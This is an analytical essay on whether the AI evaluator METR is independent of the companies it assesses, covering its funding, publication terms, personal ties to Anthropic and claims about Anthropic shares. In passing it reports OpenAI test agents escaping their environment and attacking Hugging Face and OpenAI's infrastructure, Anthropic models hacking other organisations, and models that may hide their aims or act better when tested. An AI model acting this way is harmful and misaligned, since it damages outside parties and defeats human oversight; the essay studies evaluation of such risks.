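Because the ban includes the words "at the direction of", an employee can't put money into a charitable fund and ask the fund to pass it on. The ban doesn't mention former employees or outside investors. Money that began as shares in an AI company could therefore still reach METR through another donor, and critics claim that some of it has.

Refusing company money removes the incentive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, whose clients paid them and could replace them. But AI companies still influence the job market METR hires from. In the same appeal, METR said that it has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and that the companies' rapidly rising pay makes this hard. Donations help METR compete for these people, but some of them may still hope for a job at a company they evaluate.

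### Free tokens and conflict rules

METR does accept free use of the companies' models. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering, and its *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of free tokens for one investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

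The $400,000 is under 1% of the $71 million in commitments, so METR could probably afford to buy that many tokens for a publicly available model. Free tokens alone are therefore weak grounds for suspecting it of leniency. But METR cannot buy access to a company's unreleased models or to its records of what its models did. A donor also could not have raised METR's rate limits (the cap on how fast a customer can send requests), which OpenAI did so that the investigators could process their data in time.

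METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose, in its reports on companies, any that remain. This is stronger than disclosure alone, but how well it works depends on what METR counts as a conflict and when it thinks one can be removed. These questions have come up mainly over personal ties between METR's staff and Anthropic's.

METR (2026) assigns information, including details of its funding and its relationships with AI companies, to six confidentiality levels, which range from public to a level that most of its own staff cannot see. Companies would be unlikely to share secrets with an evaluator that had no such rules, but the rules also mean that outsiders cannot assume they know about every relationship METR has.

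METR takes no payment from companies for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. Its reports describe the terms of each engagement, and recent ones begin with a short statement on whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. These practices are fairly new.

### From private tests to the Frontier Risk Report

METR's early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude gave the public very little assurance. METR later said that nobody should regard it as having audited either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It also lacked enough access for a proper evaluation. The testers could not train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never saw the version that OpenAI released.

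Some later agreements allowed METR to publish but required it to submit certain reports for the company's approval. METR negotiated better terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examines whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

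Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR wrote afterward. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

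The companies kept considerable influence over what METR published. Until a company had approved information for the report, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. The public report names four participants, but if a fifth had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would not know. A company could also threaten to leave while negotiating which passages to redact, which gave METR a reason to concede small points to keep it in the project.

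METR admitted that the need for "strong working relationships" had affected its choices, including the silent exit. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. Redactions removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR did not always tell readers about these cuts, because it noted redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

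METR also dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A careful researcher would cut such claims anyway. METR mentioned the cuts while explaining how its relationships had affected its judgement, and one reader of the summary took this as an admission that it had protected those relationships, which goes further than what METR wrote. METR did not say whether it had applied the same standard to flattering claims. If it required stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, the report would favour the companies even if every sentence in it were true.

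The same reader thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. That was probably right in early 2026. By autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and few organisations had METR's experience. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes evaluators as a formerly sleepy corner of the industry and says companies now wanted them to rescue it. METR can use this demand to bargain for better terms, though the accord does not oblige any company to choose METR.

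### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

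Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another.

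The investigation covered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's handling of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR reported that the agreed period began on 26 June, but that virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. So the data OpenAI supplied may have narrowed the investigation more than the formal terms did.

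OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 in the public report. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

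Critics thought OpenAI had too much control over the report. One argued that people in any other industry would refuse to call such a report independent, since OpenAI could remove material from it and decide whether to invite METR again. Others objected to the narrow scope and the small team. The investigators could not run new tests on the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. They had so little time that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR itself called "often-unreliable". For this they mostly used an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident, and critics asked whether OpenAI would have let them use another company's model.

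The critic who said the report was not independent blamed OpenAI and praised the investigators for doing what they could. The critic also suggested a law requiring companies to let investigators in after serious enough incidents, with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US. Investigators with legal powers would not need to worry about whether a company would invite them back.

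METR wrote that it had been "consciously aware" that its conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its claims and conclusions. Such caution could serve the public, because a harsh report might leave people with no outside account of the next incident. But it also means that METR partly shaped its report on this incident with aims other than explaining what happened.

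OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied more complete data when they complained about gaps, which METR thought had made the report much stronger. This also counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that wanted only a friendly endorsement would have had little reason to do it.

### Anthropic's broader terms

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much wider access. Six METR employees became embedded evaluators, with continuing access like that of employees. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

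METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the nature of these removals and say whether it thinks they are justified. In August, OpenAI's right to request removals had covered any non-public information beyond the scope and terms. Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs the company's permission to publish the results of its narrower reviews.

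Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably end it, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial conditions. The operational condition is harder to meet, because an embedded team cannot work without Anthropic's laptops, tools and cooperation.

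Working in the company's offices may also make METR's staff sympathetic to the people there, a risk known in accountants' rules as a familiarity threat. METR will learn more about Anthropic while becoming closer to its staff. Li's study of grant reviewers found a small net benefit from a similar combination of knowledge and closeness, but her reviewers sat on large committees, and METR has six people at Anthropic.

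### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's published work is the best available evidence of whether its dependence on access makes it lenient. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first three reviews reached these conclusions:

| METR's review | Subject | View of Anthropic's conclusion | Main criticism |
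|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees that the risk is low | The models might pursue bad aims without revealing this in their reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims are weak, and the model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| May 2026 | Catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models automating research | Agrees that the risk is very low | The evidence in the report does not adequately support the conclusion |

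The May review is the strongest evidence against leniency. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR thought the results were little help in judging the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably disagree that the risk was very low.

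A lenient reviewer would be less likely than an impartial one to publish such a criticism. How far the criticism should reduce an observer's suspicion of METR depends on the kind of leniency the observer suspects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the observer starts with a 20% suspicion that METR is lenient. If lenient reviewers would publish this criticism of a weak report 10% of the time and impartial ones 60%, the suspicion should fall to 4%. But a reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with a company might criticise its reasoning freely and avoid rejecting its conclusion. If lenient reviewers of this kind would publish the criticism 40% of the time, the suspicion should fall only to 14%.

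METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews. The simplest explanation is that the conclusions were right, and METR gave reasons for thinking so. In March, METR wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. In May, it relied on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Both reasons are sensible, but they rely partly on evidence from after the model's release. A reviewer advising Anthropic before the release would have had a weaker case for agreeing.

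The October 2025 review was more favourable. METR found the evidence reasonably complete and the reasoning mostly clear. In a footnote to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR discloses that an earlier draft listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with 3 and 9 in the published version. METR explains that Anthropic had dealt with many of them by improving its own report, which is one purpose of a review. Readers see only the final list, so they cannot check this for each issue.

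METR changed its practice in 2026. For the March and May reviews, it published one assessment of the report Anthropic first sent and another of the revised version, and advised readers to use the first assessment. This makes it much harder for a company to negotiate criticism away unnoticed, at least once METR has completed a review.

In October and November 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. It also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In May, METR had complained that Anthropic overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. In the new assessment, METR examined the acceleration itself rather than only commenting on the company's argument.

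### What a published report cannot reveal

Harsh findings show that METR is willing to publish some criticism, but not how much it left out. If METR found ten serious problems at a company and published seven, a reader who didn't know the total might not be able to distinguish its report from a complete one by an evaluator who had found only seven.

METR's statements about redactions help with part of this problem. A reader who trusts METR learns that the company removed nothing METR thought important to its conclusions. They do not cover claims METR dropped before the company saw them, questions outside the agreed scope, or tests METR never proposed for fear of a refusal. The same wish for good relations that worries readers could also affect METR's judgement of what was important.

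METR does not always assess whether a company's omissions are justified. In October 2025 it examined Anthropic's redactions against four criteria and found them justified, although it could not publish the company's answers to a checklist of assumptions on which the review depended. The May 2026 review covered a report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring. In the updated version, METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

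Readers can detect some omissions by comparing accounts from people with different interests. OpenAI's 37-page report on the July incident contained almost no examples of what the agents had written to one another, whereas METR and Redwood's 91-page report quoted many. But OpenAI controlled the non-public information in both. Hugging Face's report is a better check in this respect because the company used evidence from its own systems, which OpenAI could not redact. Most evaluations have no outside victim with its own records, so people inside the company being evaluated may be the only ones who can say what is missing.

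### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

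Korbak wrote that someone at OpenAI told him verbally that the company was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, and denied leaking any (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

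The researchers suspected other motives. Korbak believed that OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni thought the company had punished all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what their open letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to working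 with them.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee who is allowed to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule on confidential information while doing so. The dismissals could therefore have arisen from contact with METR even if that contact was allowed. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers say in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policy.

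On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test it had run with Redwood on OpenAI's internal monitoring. This is only modest evidence that OpenAI kept working with METR after the dismissals, because part of the work may predate them.

The dismissals could weaken future evaluations even if OpenAI's reasons were sound. Investigators depend on employees to tell them which records exist and which questions to ask. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company might search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If employees do not know what OpenAI objected to, they are safest telling an evaluator as little as possible. METR would then learn less at OpenAI even if its contract stayed the same, and it might not know what it had missed.

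## Personal ties between METR and Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, a month before METR's team moved into Anthropic, the company's chief executive called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for every frontier AI company to admit outside evaluators. These evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and of the training that produces them. METR was the only evaluator he named as an example. Anthropic had already asked METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

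Within days the New York Post reported that METR had personal links to Amodei and to effective altruism. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeated the main claims. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose head, Paul Christiano, had been Amodei's housemate and OpenAI colleague. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism at university. Its chief scientist and several other staff came from the University of Oxford, an alleged hub of the movement. The Blaze added that Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, and concluded that METR was "not as independent as advertised".

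### Paul Christiano and METR's origins

The Post correctly described METR's origins. Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and started ARC Evals, which separated from ARC in December 2023 and became METR, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Accounts differ on Christiano's role in its founding. TIME says Barnes founded it alone under ARC's umbrella, whereas Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) says she was hired to run a new project at ARC. Open Philanthropy disclosed the shared house in 2017.

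Christiano later became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whom Anthropic named in September 2023. The trustees hold no shares in the company but can appoint some of its directors. METR was still part of ARC, so for about three months Christiano both headed METR's parent organisation and helped to oversee a company whose model METR had tested.

Very few people have ever been Anthropic trustees, so Christiano's tie to the company is unusual in the field. Being a trustee might have made him want Anthropic's safety record to look good. But a trustee who cares about the company's mission also has a reason to want bad news early, and he had no shares that would lose value if it came out.

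Christiano left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for a government post in April 2024, 18 months before METR's first published review of an Anthropic risk report. His trusteeship is therefore a better reason to question ARC Evals' work in late 2023 than METR's recent reviews. He may still have influenced METR's outlook through its original staff and research questions, but that would reflect shared beliefs rather than a favour to Anthropic.

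Barnes has her own link to Amodei. She spent three years at OpenAI, so the two must have overlapped there before he left in late 2020. She told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside. A former job like hers is hard to interpret because it might leave an evaluator with friends at a company, a grievance against it, or both.

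### The marriage, Oxford and student effective altruism

Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky connected Anthropic to Open Philanthropy until 2024, but METR does not list Open Philanthropy among its supporters, so the marriage doesn't connect METR to Anthropic. Karnofsky now works for Anthropic, the company under review, so the marriage would matter more if he supervised METR's access or negotiated over its reports.

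A degree from Oxford is almost no evidence of a personal tie, since the university has more than 26,000 students. A job at one of its small institutes devoted to effective altruism or AI risk would be a closer tie, but such jobs are common among people who entered AI safety early, because there were few other places to work on the subject.

Student membership of effective altruism is common for the same reason, and METR's leaders share this tie with Anthropic's. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and once wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. It adds that many early and senior Anthropic employees identified as effective altruists or had worked for the movement's organisations.

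Shared ties to effective altruism could make an evaluator trust Anthropic's motives more than other companies'. But effective altruists also fear catastrophe from AI, which could make them harsher towards any company that builds it. Some of Anthropic's sharpest critics belong to the movement, and the forum post itself accuses the company of playing down its connections to effective altruism. Barnes's involvement as a student therefore gives an outsider little idea whether METR will be too lenient or too severe.

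If these ties bias METR, the clearest sign would be that it treats companies differently, for example by accepting weaker evidence from Anthropic than from Meta. OpenAI and Google are poorer comparisons because Barnes used to work at OpenAI and at DeepMind, which Google owns. The Frontier Risk Report covered all four companies, but METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between them, which makes it harder for outsiders to check for different treatment.

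Readers can also compare METR's investigations into hacking. METR examined OpenAI's agents in August and then began work on the four Anthropic incidents. Amodei describes the incidents at companies other than OpenAI, including his own, as similar but less severe. If METR reached the same view, the reason could be either the facts or its sympathies. To tell which, readers would need to know whether METR asked both companies for the same kinds of records and drew equally firm conclusions from similar gaps in them.

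### The ties that METR has disclosed

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and share a building with some of them. These ties matter more than most of the Post's claims because they involve current METR staff. Infobae also reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Friendships of that kind are common in a field this small, so they are weak evidence that METR as a whole is biased. They matter much more when an evaluator is reviewing a friend's work and might have to say in public that, for example, the friend's monitoring system does not work. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's employees are encouraged to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic's safety researchers are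 the employees most likely to do so, and also the most likely to have friends at METR.

Readers need to know whether anyone who wrote a particular review has a partner or close friend at the company concerned, and whether that partner or friend worked on what METR was judging. A general disclosure does not help much with this. METR could give readers this information without naming anyone, for example by stating that nobody who wrote a review lives with an Anthropic employee, or that one author has a close friend there who had no part in the work under review.

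Journalists who cover AI face similar decisions. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. The reporter may write about its competitors or the wider industry, but the article must disclose the conflict. Transformer does not disclose friendships. METR therefore discloses more about friendships than Transformer, which criticised the field for its insularity. But readers can often compare several reporters' accounts of the same company, while no other evaluator has METR's access to Anthropic.

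### Could an accountant with these ties audit the company?

The strongest criticism of METR is Gyges's point that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. This holds however common such ties are, because a firm with personal ties to every local accountant would still need to find an auditor from elsewhere.

The strictest rules on relatives in IESBA's international code for accountants cover only those who are directors or senior officers of the audited company, or who can strongly influence the accounts being audited. The closest equivalents at an AI company are the people who run it, train the model under review or write the risk report.

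| Tie to the audited company | What the accountants' code requires | A comparable case in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse, live-in partner or dependant in one of these posts | The auditor may not join the team | The evaluator's wife leads the company's risk assessments |
| Parent, sibling or grown-up child in one of these posts | The firm assesses the danger and may remove the auditor or give her other tasks | The evaluator's brother trains the model |
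| Close friend in one of these posts | The auditor must consult her firm, which may take the same steps | The evaluator shares a house with an author of the risk report |
| The auditor used to hold one of these posts | She may not join if she held it during the period under audit; for earlier service, the firm assesses the danger | The evaluator helped to write the safety policy she is now checking |
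| Someone at the audit firm is a director of the company | Forbidden, even if that person is not on the audit team | The head of ARC was a trustee of Anthropic while ARC housed the evaluator |

The code has no separate rule on housing. It treats a partner much like a spouse, and an ordinary housemate would come under the rule on close relationships. Having shared a house years ago would not automatically bar either person from an audit, and Christiano does not carry out METR's reviews. A degree, a student society or a former colleague's marriage would not keep anyone off an audit either.

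Christiano's trusteeship is the exception. Trustees help choose directors, and that role is close enough to a director's that an audit firm would probably have had to turn down the work or ask him to resign. The problem ended when METR left ARC.

Friendship with a client can also disqualify an auditor. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission over two of its audit partners. One had become too close a friend of a client's finance chief, and the other had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. The commission charged that the auditors lacked independence, which breaches the rules even when the accounts are correct. These were its first cases over close personal relationships between auditors and clients.

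Gyges's comparison is therefore right about partners and close friends in important posts, but it does not rule out METR as an organisation. The accountants' rules apply mainly to the people on the audit team. METR could meet a similar standard by keeping anyone with a close tie to a company off the team that reviews it.

Anthropic's own standard is weaker on this point, because its conditions on shares and dependence do not cover an evaluator's partner, family or friends. According to Clubic, METR's embedded team works separately from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those researchers cannot see the team's work. The separation mainly protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also makes it harder for a colleague with friends at the company to influence a finding.

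### Who else could do the work?

Even some people who think METR is too close to Anthropic say they know of no better candidate. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. She worries more that the number of people who can independently evaluate frontier AI systems is growing too slowly.

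The shortage looks real. METR listed 27 technical staff in November 2026, not counting its leaders. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each took six embedded evaluators, they would need 24 in total. Demand could rise further if legislation includes embedded evaluators, as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how few people the field draws on. METR and Redwood Research both took part, but METR disclosed that Redwood's only investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, was under contract to METR at the time. By November he was on METR's staff list. Having two organisations involved therefore gave the public less of a second opinion than it might appear.

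A shortage of evaluators is a reason to use METR, but it doesn't justify putting someone with close ties to Anthropic on the team that evaluates the company. Suppose 7 of METR's 27 technical staff had a partner or close friend at Anthropic. A team of six chosen at random would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If METR checked for such ties first, it could choose from the other 20. The seven could work on evaluations of other companies, where they might have fewer close ties.

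Not all of the work needs the same rare skills. Judging whether a model is hiding its aims takes specialists, and most of them know one another. Checking whether a company kept a written commitment, or reconstructing who knew about an incident and when, is closer to what auditors and accident investigators already do. METR could add people from those professions to its teams, or other bodies could hire them. In *Clarifying METR’s auditing role*, METR offered to help governments and other auditors run evaluations it had designed. This would let people outside METR's circle use its methods, but they would inherit any mistakes in the design.

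By October 2026, Anthropic had begun to use other evaluators, including SecureBio and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty's planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

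Other organizations can do some of METR's work at Anthropic, but none is a full substitute. SecureBio is reviewing only one kind of danger, and Anthropic describes all its partnerships other than the one with METR as early, with less access and weaker rights to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models, but it funds and partners with METR, so the two are not wholly separate.

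Evaluators from other backgrounds have different ties, some involving more money. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients, so it gains when businesses trust Claude. Hugging Face hosts freely available models that compete with Anthropic's, which might make it too harsh on Anthropic. An informed observer could reasonably worry more about Faculty's commercial interest than about a METR evaluator's student society.

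Anthropic also chooses its reviewers, which experts told Reuters was a concern for independence. Even an evaluator with no friends at the company might hold back criticism if it hoped to be invited again. The negotiations over terms were not especially friendly, however. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open. The day before Anthropic announced the agreement, METR publicly proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish assessments promptly. Private interviews would also let evaluators hear what employees might otherwise tell only people they know.

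## Anthropic shares as a source of safety grants

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei named METR as an example of an outside evaluator, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed in a long post on X that METR's funding depended on Anthropic's share price (kevinnbass, 2026). He argued that Dustin Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now made up most of the portfolio. According to Bass, Good Ventures paid for most of the safety field, so METR and its funders could not let Anthropic fail. He concluded that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a Congressional investigation. The post soon had nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which had not checked the claim.

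### Where the shares went

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave away their Anthropic shares. Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on the company's board. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it on the public market.

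It is unknown whether that nonprofit is Good Ventures, and the couple's spokesman declined to name it. Moskovitz said, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit," which suggests Good Ventures but does not prove it, since rich donors often have more than one charitable body. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. Protos also looked at Good Ventures' latest available tax filing, which lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private investments under general headings, so Anthropic's absence from the list does not show whether Good Ventures holds the shares.

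Neither reply fully answers Bass. A foundation has more to give away when the shares it holds rise in value, even if its founders receive nothing. If Good Ventures holds the shares, Anthropic's success will increase the money available to Coefficient's grantees.

### How much the stake is worth

Forbes estimated that the couple had donated at most 0.8% of Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026 that investors had valued it at $965 billion, so the donated stake was then worth at most $7.7 billion (0.8% of $965 billion). Bass treated this upper limit as the actual value.

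The true value could be much lower, depending on the date of the $500 million estimate. In March 2025, around the time of the gift, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, so $500 million was about 0.8% of the company. But Forbes still gave the $500 million figure in November, when the latest valuation was $183 billion. If the estimate was based on that valuation, the stake was 0.27% of the company and would have been worth $2.6 billion in May 2026. Anthropic has also issued new shares since then, which reduces earlier holders' percentage stakes.

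Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in total assets in its tax filing. The $7.7 billion figure for its Anthropic shares is 76% of that, but this percentage doesn't reliably show how much of the portfolio was in Anthropic. The $7.7 billion is an outsider's upper limit, and the two figures have different dates. Foundations file months after their tax year ends, so the $10.1 billion predates the May valuation and may predate the gift. If the filing left out the shares, their value would also need to be added to the total.

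The table below assumes that Good Ventures holds the shares, that the filing left them out, and that Good Ventures' other assets are still worth $10.1 billion. The November figures use Anthropic's IPO valuation of about $1.5 trillion, reported in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

| Stake in Anthropic | Value in May 2026 | Share of Good Ventures' assets | Value in November 2026 | Share of Good Ventures' assets |
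|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $7.7 billion | 43% | $12 billion | 54% |
| 0.27% | $2.6 billion | 21% | $4.1 billion | 29% |

If the filing already included the shares at $500 million, these percentages would be only slightly higher. On these assumptions, Anthropic did not make up most of the portfolio when Bass wrote. It could have done so two months later, but only if the stake was close to Forbes's upper limit. The November values are also rough. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day's trading counting only existing shares, and $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, for example to staff.

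### Whether the money reaches METR

Good Ventures funds much of the safety field through Coefficient, but Bass's argument fails for METR, which does not list Coefficient among its supporters. Protos' *Amazon's $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* reports that METR receives money from both Good Ventures and Coefficient, but does not identify any grant.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave $1.515 million in 2022 to ARC, METR's parent body at the time. METR says this money was kept separate from its own work. A tally of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for 2021 and 2022 shows only $265,000, probably because it missed a later grant. Even if some of the money had helped METR, it would not have come from the couple's Anthropic shares, which they gave away more than two years later.

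FTX more closely matches the funder Bass describes. Sam Bankman-Fried bought a $500 million stake in Anthropic in April 2022, and three months later his foundation gave ARC $1.25 million. ARC returned the grant in 2024 because it thought the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

Bass's argument also fits Redwood Research better than METR. Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. But when Redwood helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so if its funder's Anthropic shares influenced Redwood at all, they gave it a reason to be harsh.

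Other early investors in Anthropic finance some of METR's listed supporters. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, who took part in that round, finances Schmidt Sciences with his wife. METR's ban on donations from company employees does not cover outside investors like them. METR did not necessarily receive proceeds from Anthropic shares, since Tallinn had made money from Skype and Schmidt from Google long before Anthropic existed.

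METR's donor list also does not show whose money it received through Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds. Some of that money could have come from people with smaller stakes in Anthropic. The company invited several people from rationalist and effective altruist circles to invest in its first round, according to one of them, who declined for fear of adding to the risk from AI.

Bass also claimed that many of METR's funders would "go under" if Anthropic did. That is wrong for Good Ventures, on the available figures. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient was on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026. Assets of $10 billion would cover about five more years at that rate, even if the Anthropic shares became worthless.

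METR would also have trouble pleasing Moskovitz by being kind to Anthropic. He told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Such statements are easy for him to make, and a founder can complain about a company's growth while his foundation benefits from it. But they give his grantees little reason to think he wants praise for the company.

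### The founders' pledge

Moskovitz and Tuna donated less than 1% of Anthropic. The company's seven founders own about 10%, and in January 2026 they pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Each founder had about $3.7 billion at the time (Fortune, 2026), which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. When Anthropic went public on 19 November, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It was worth about $150 billion when the shares opened that day at $111.50, and about $131 billion when they closed at $97.17.

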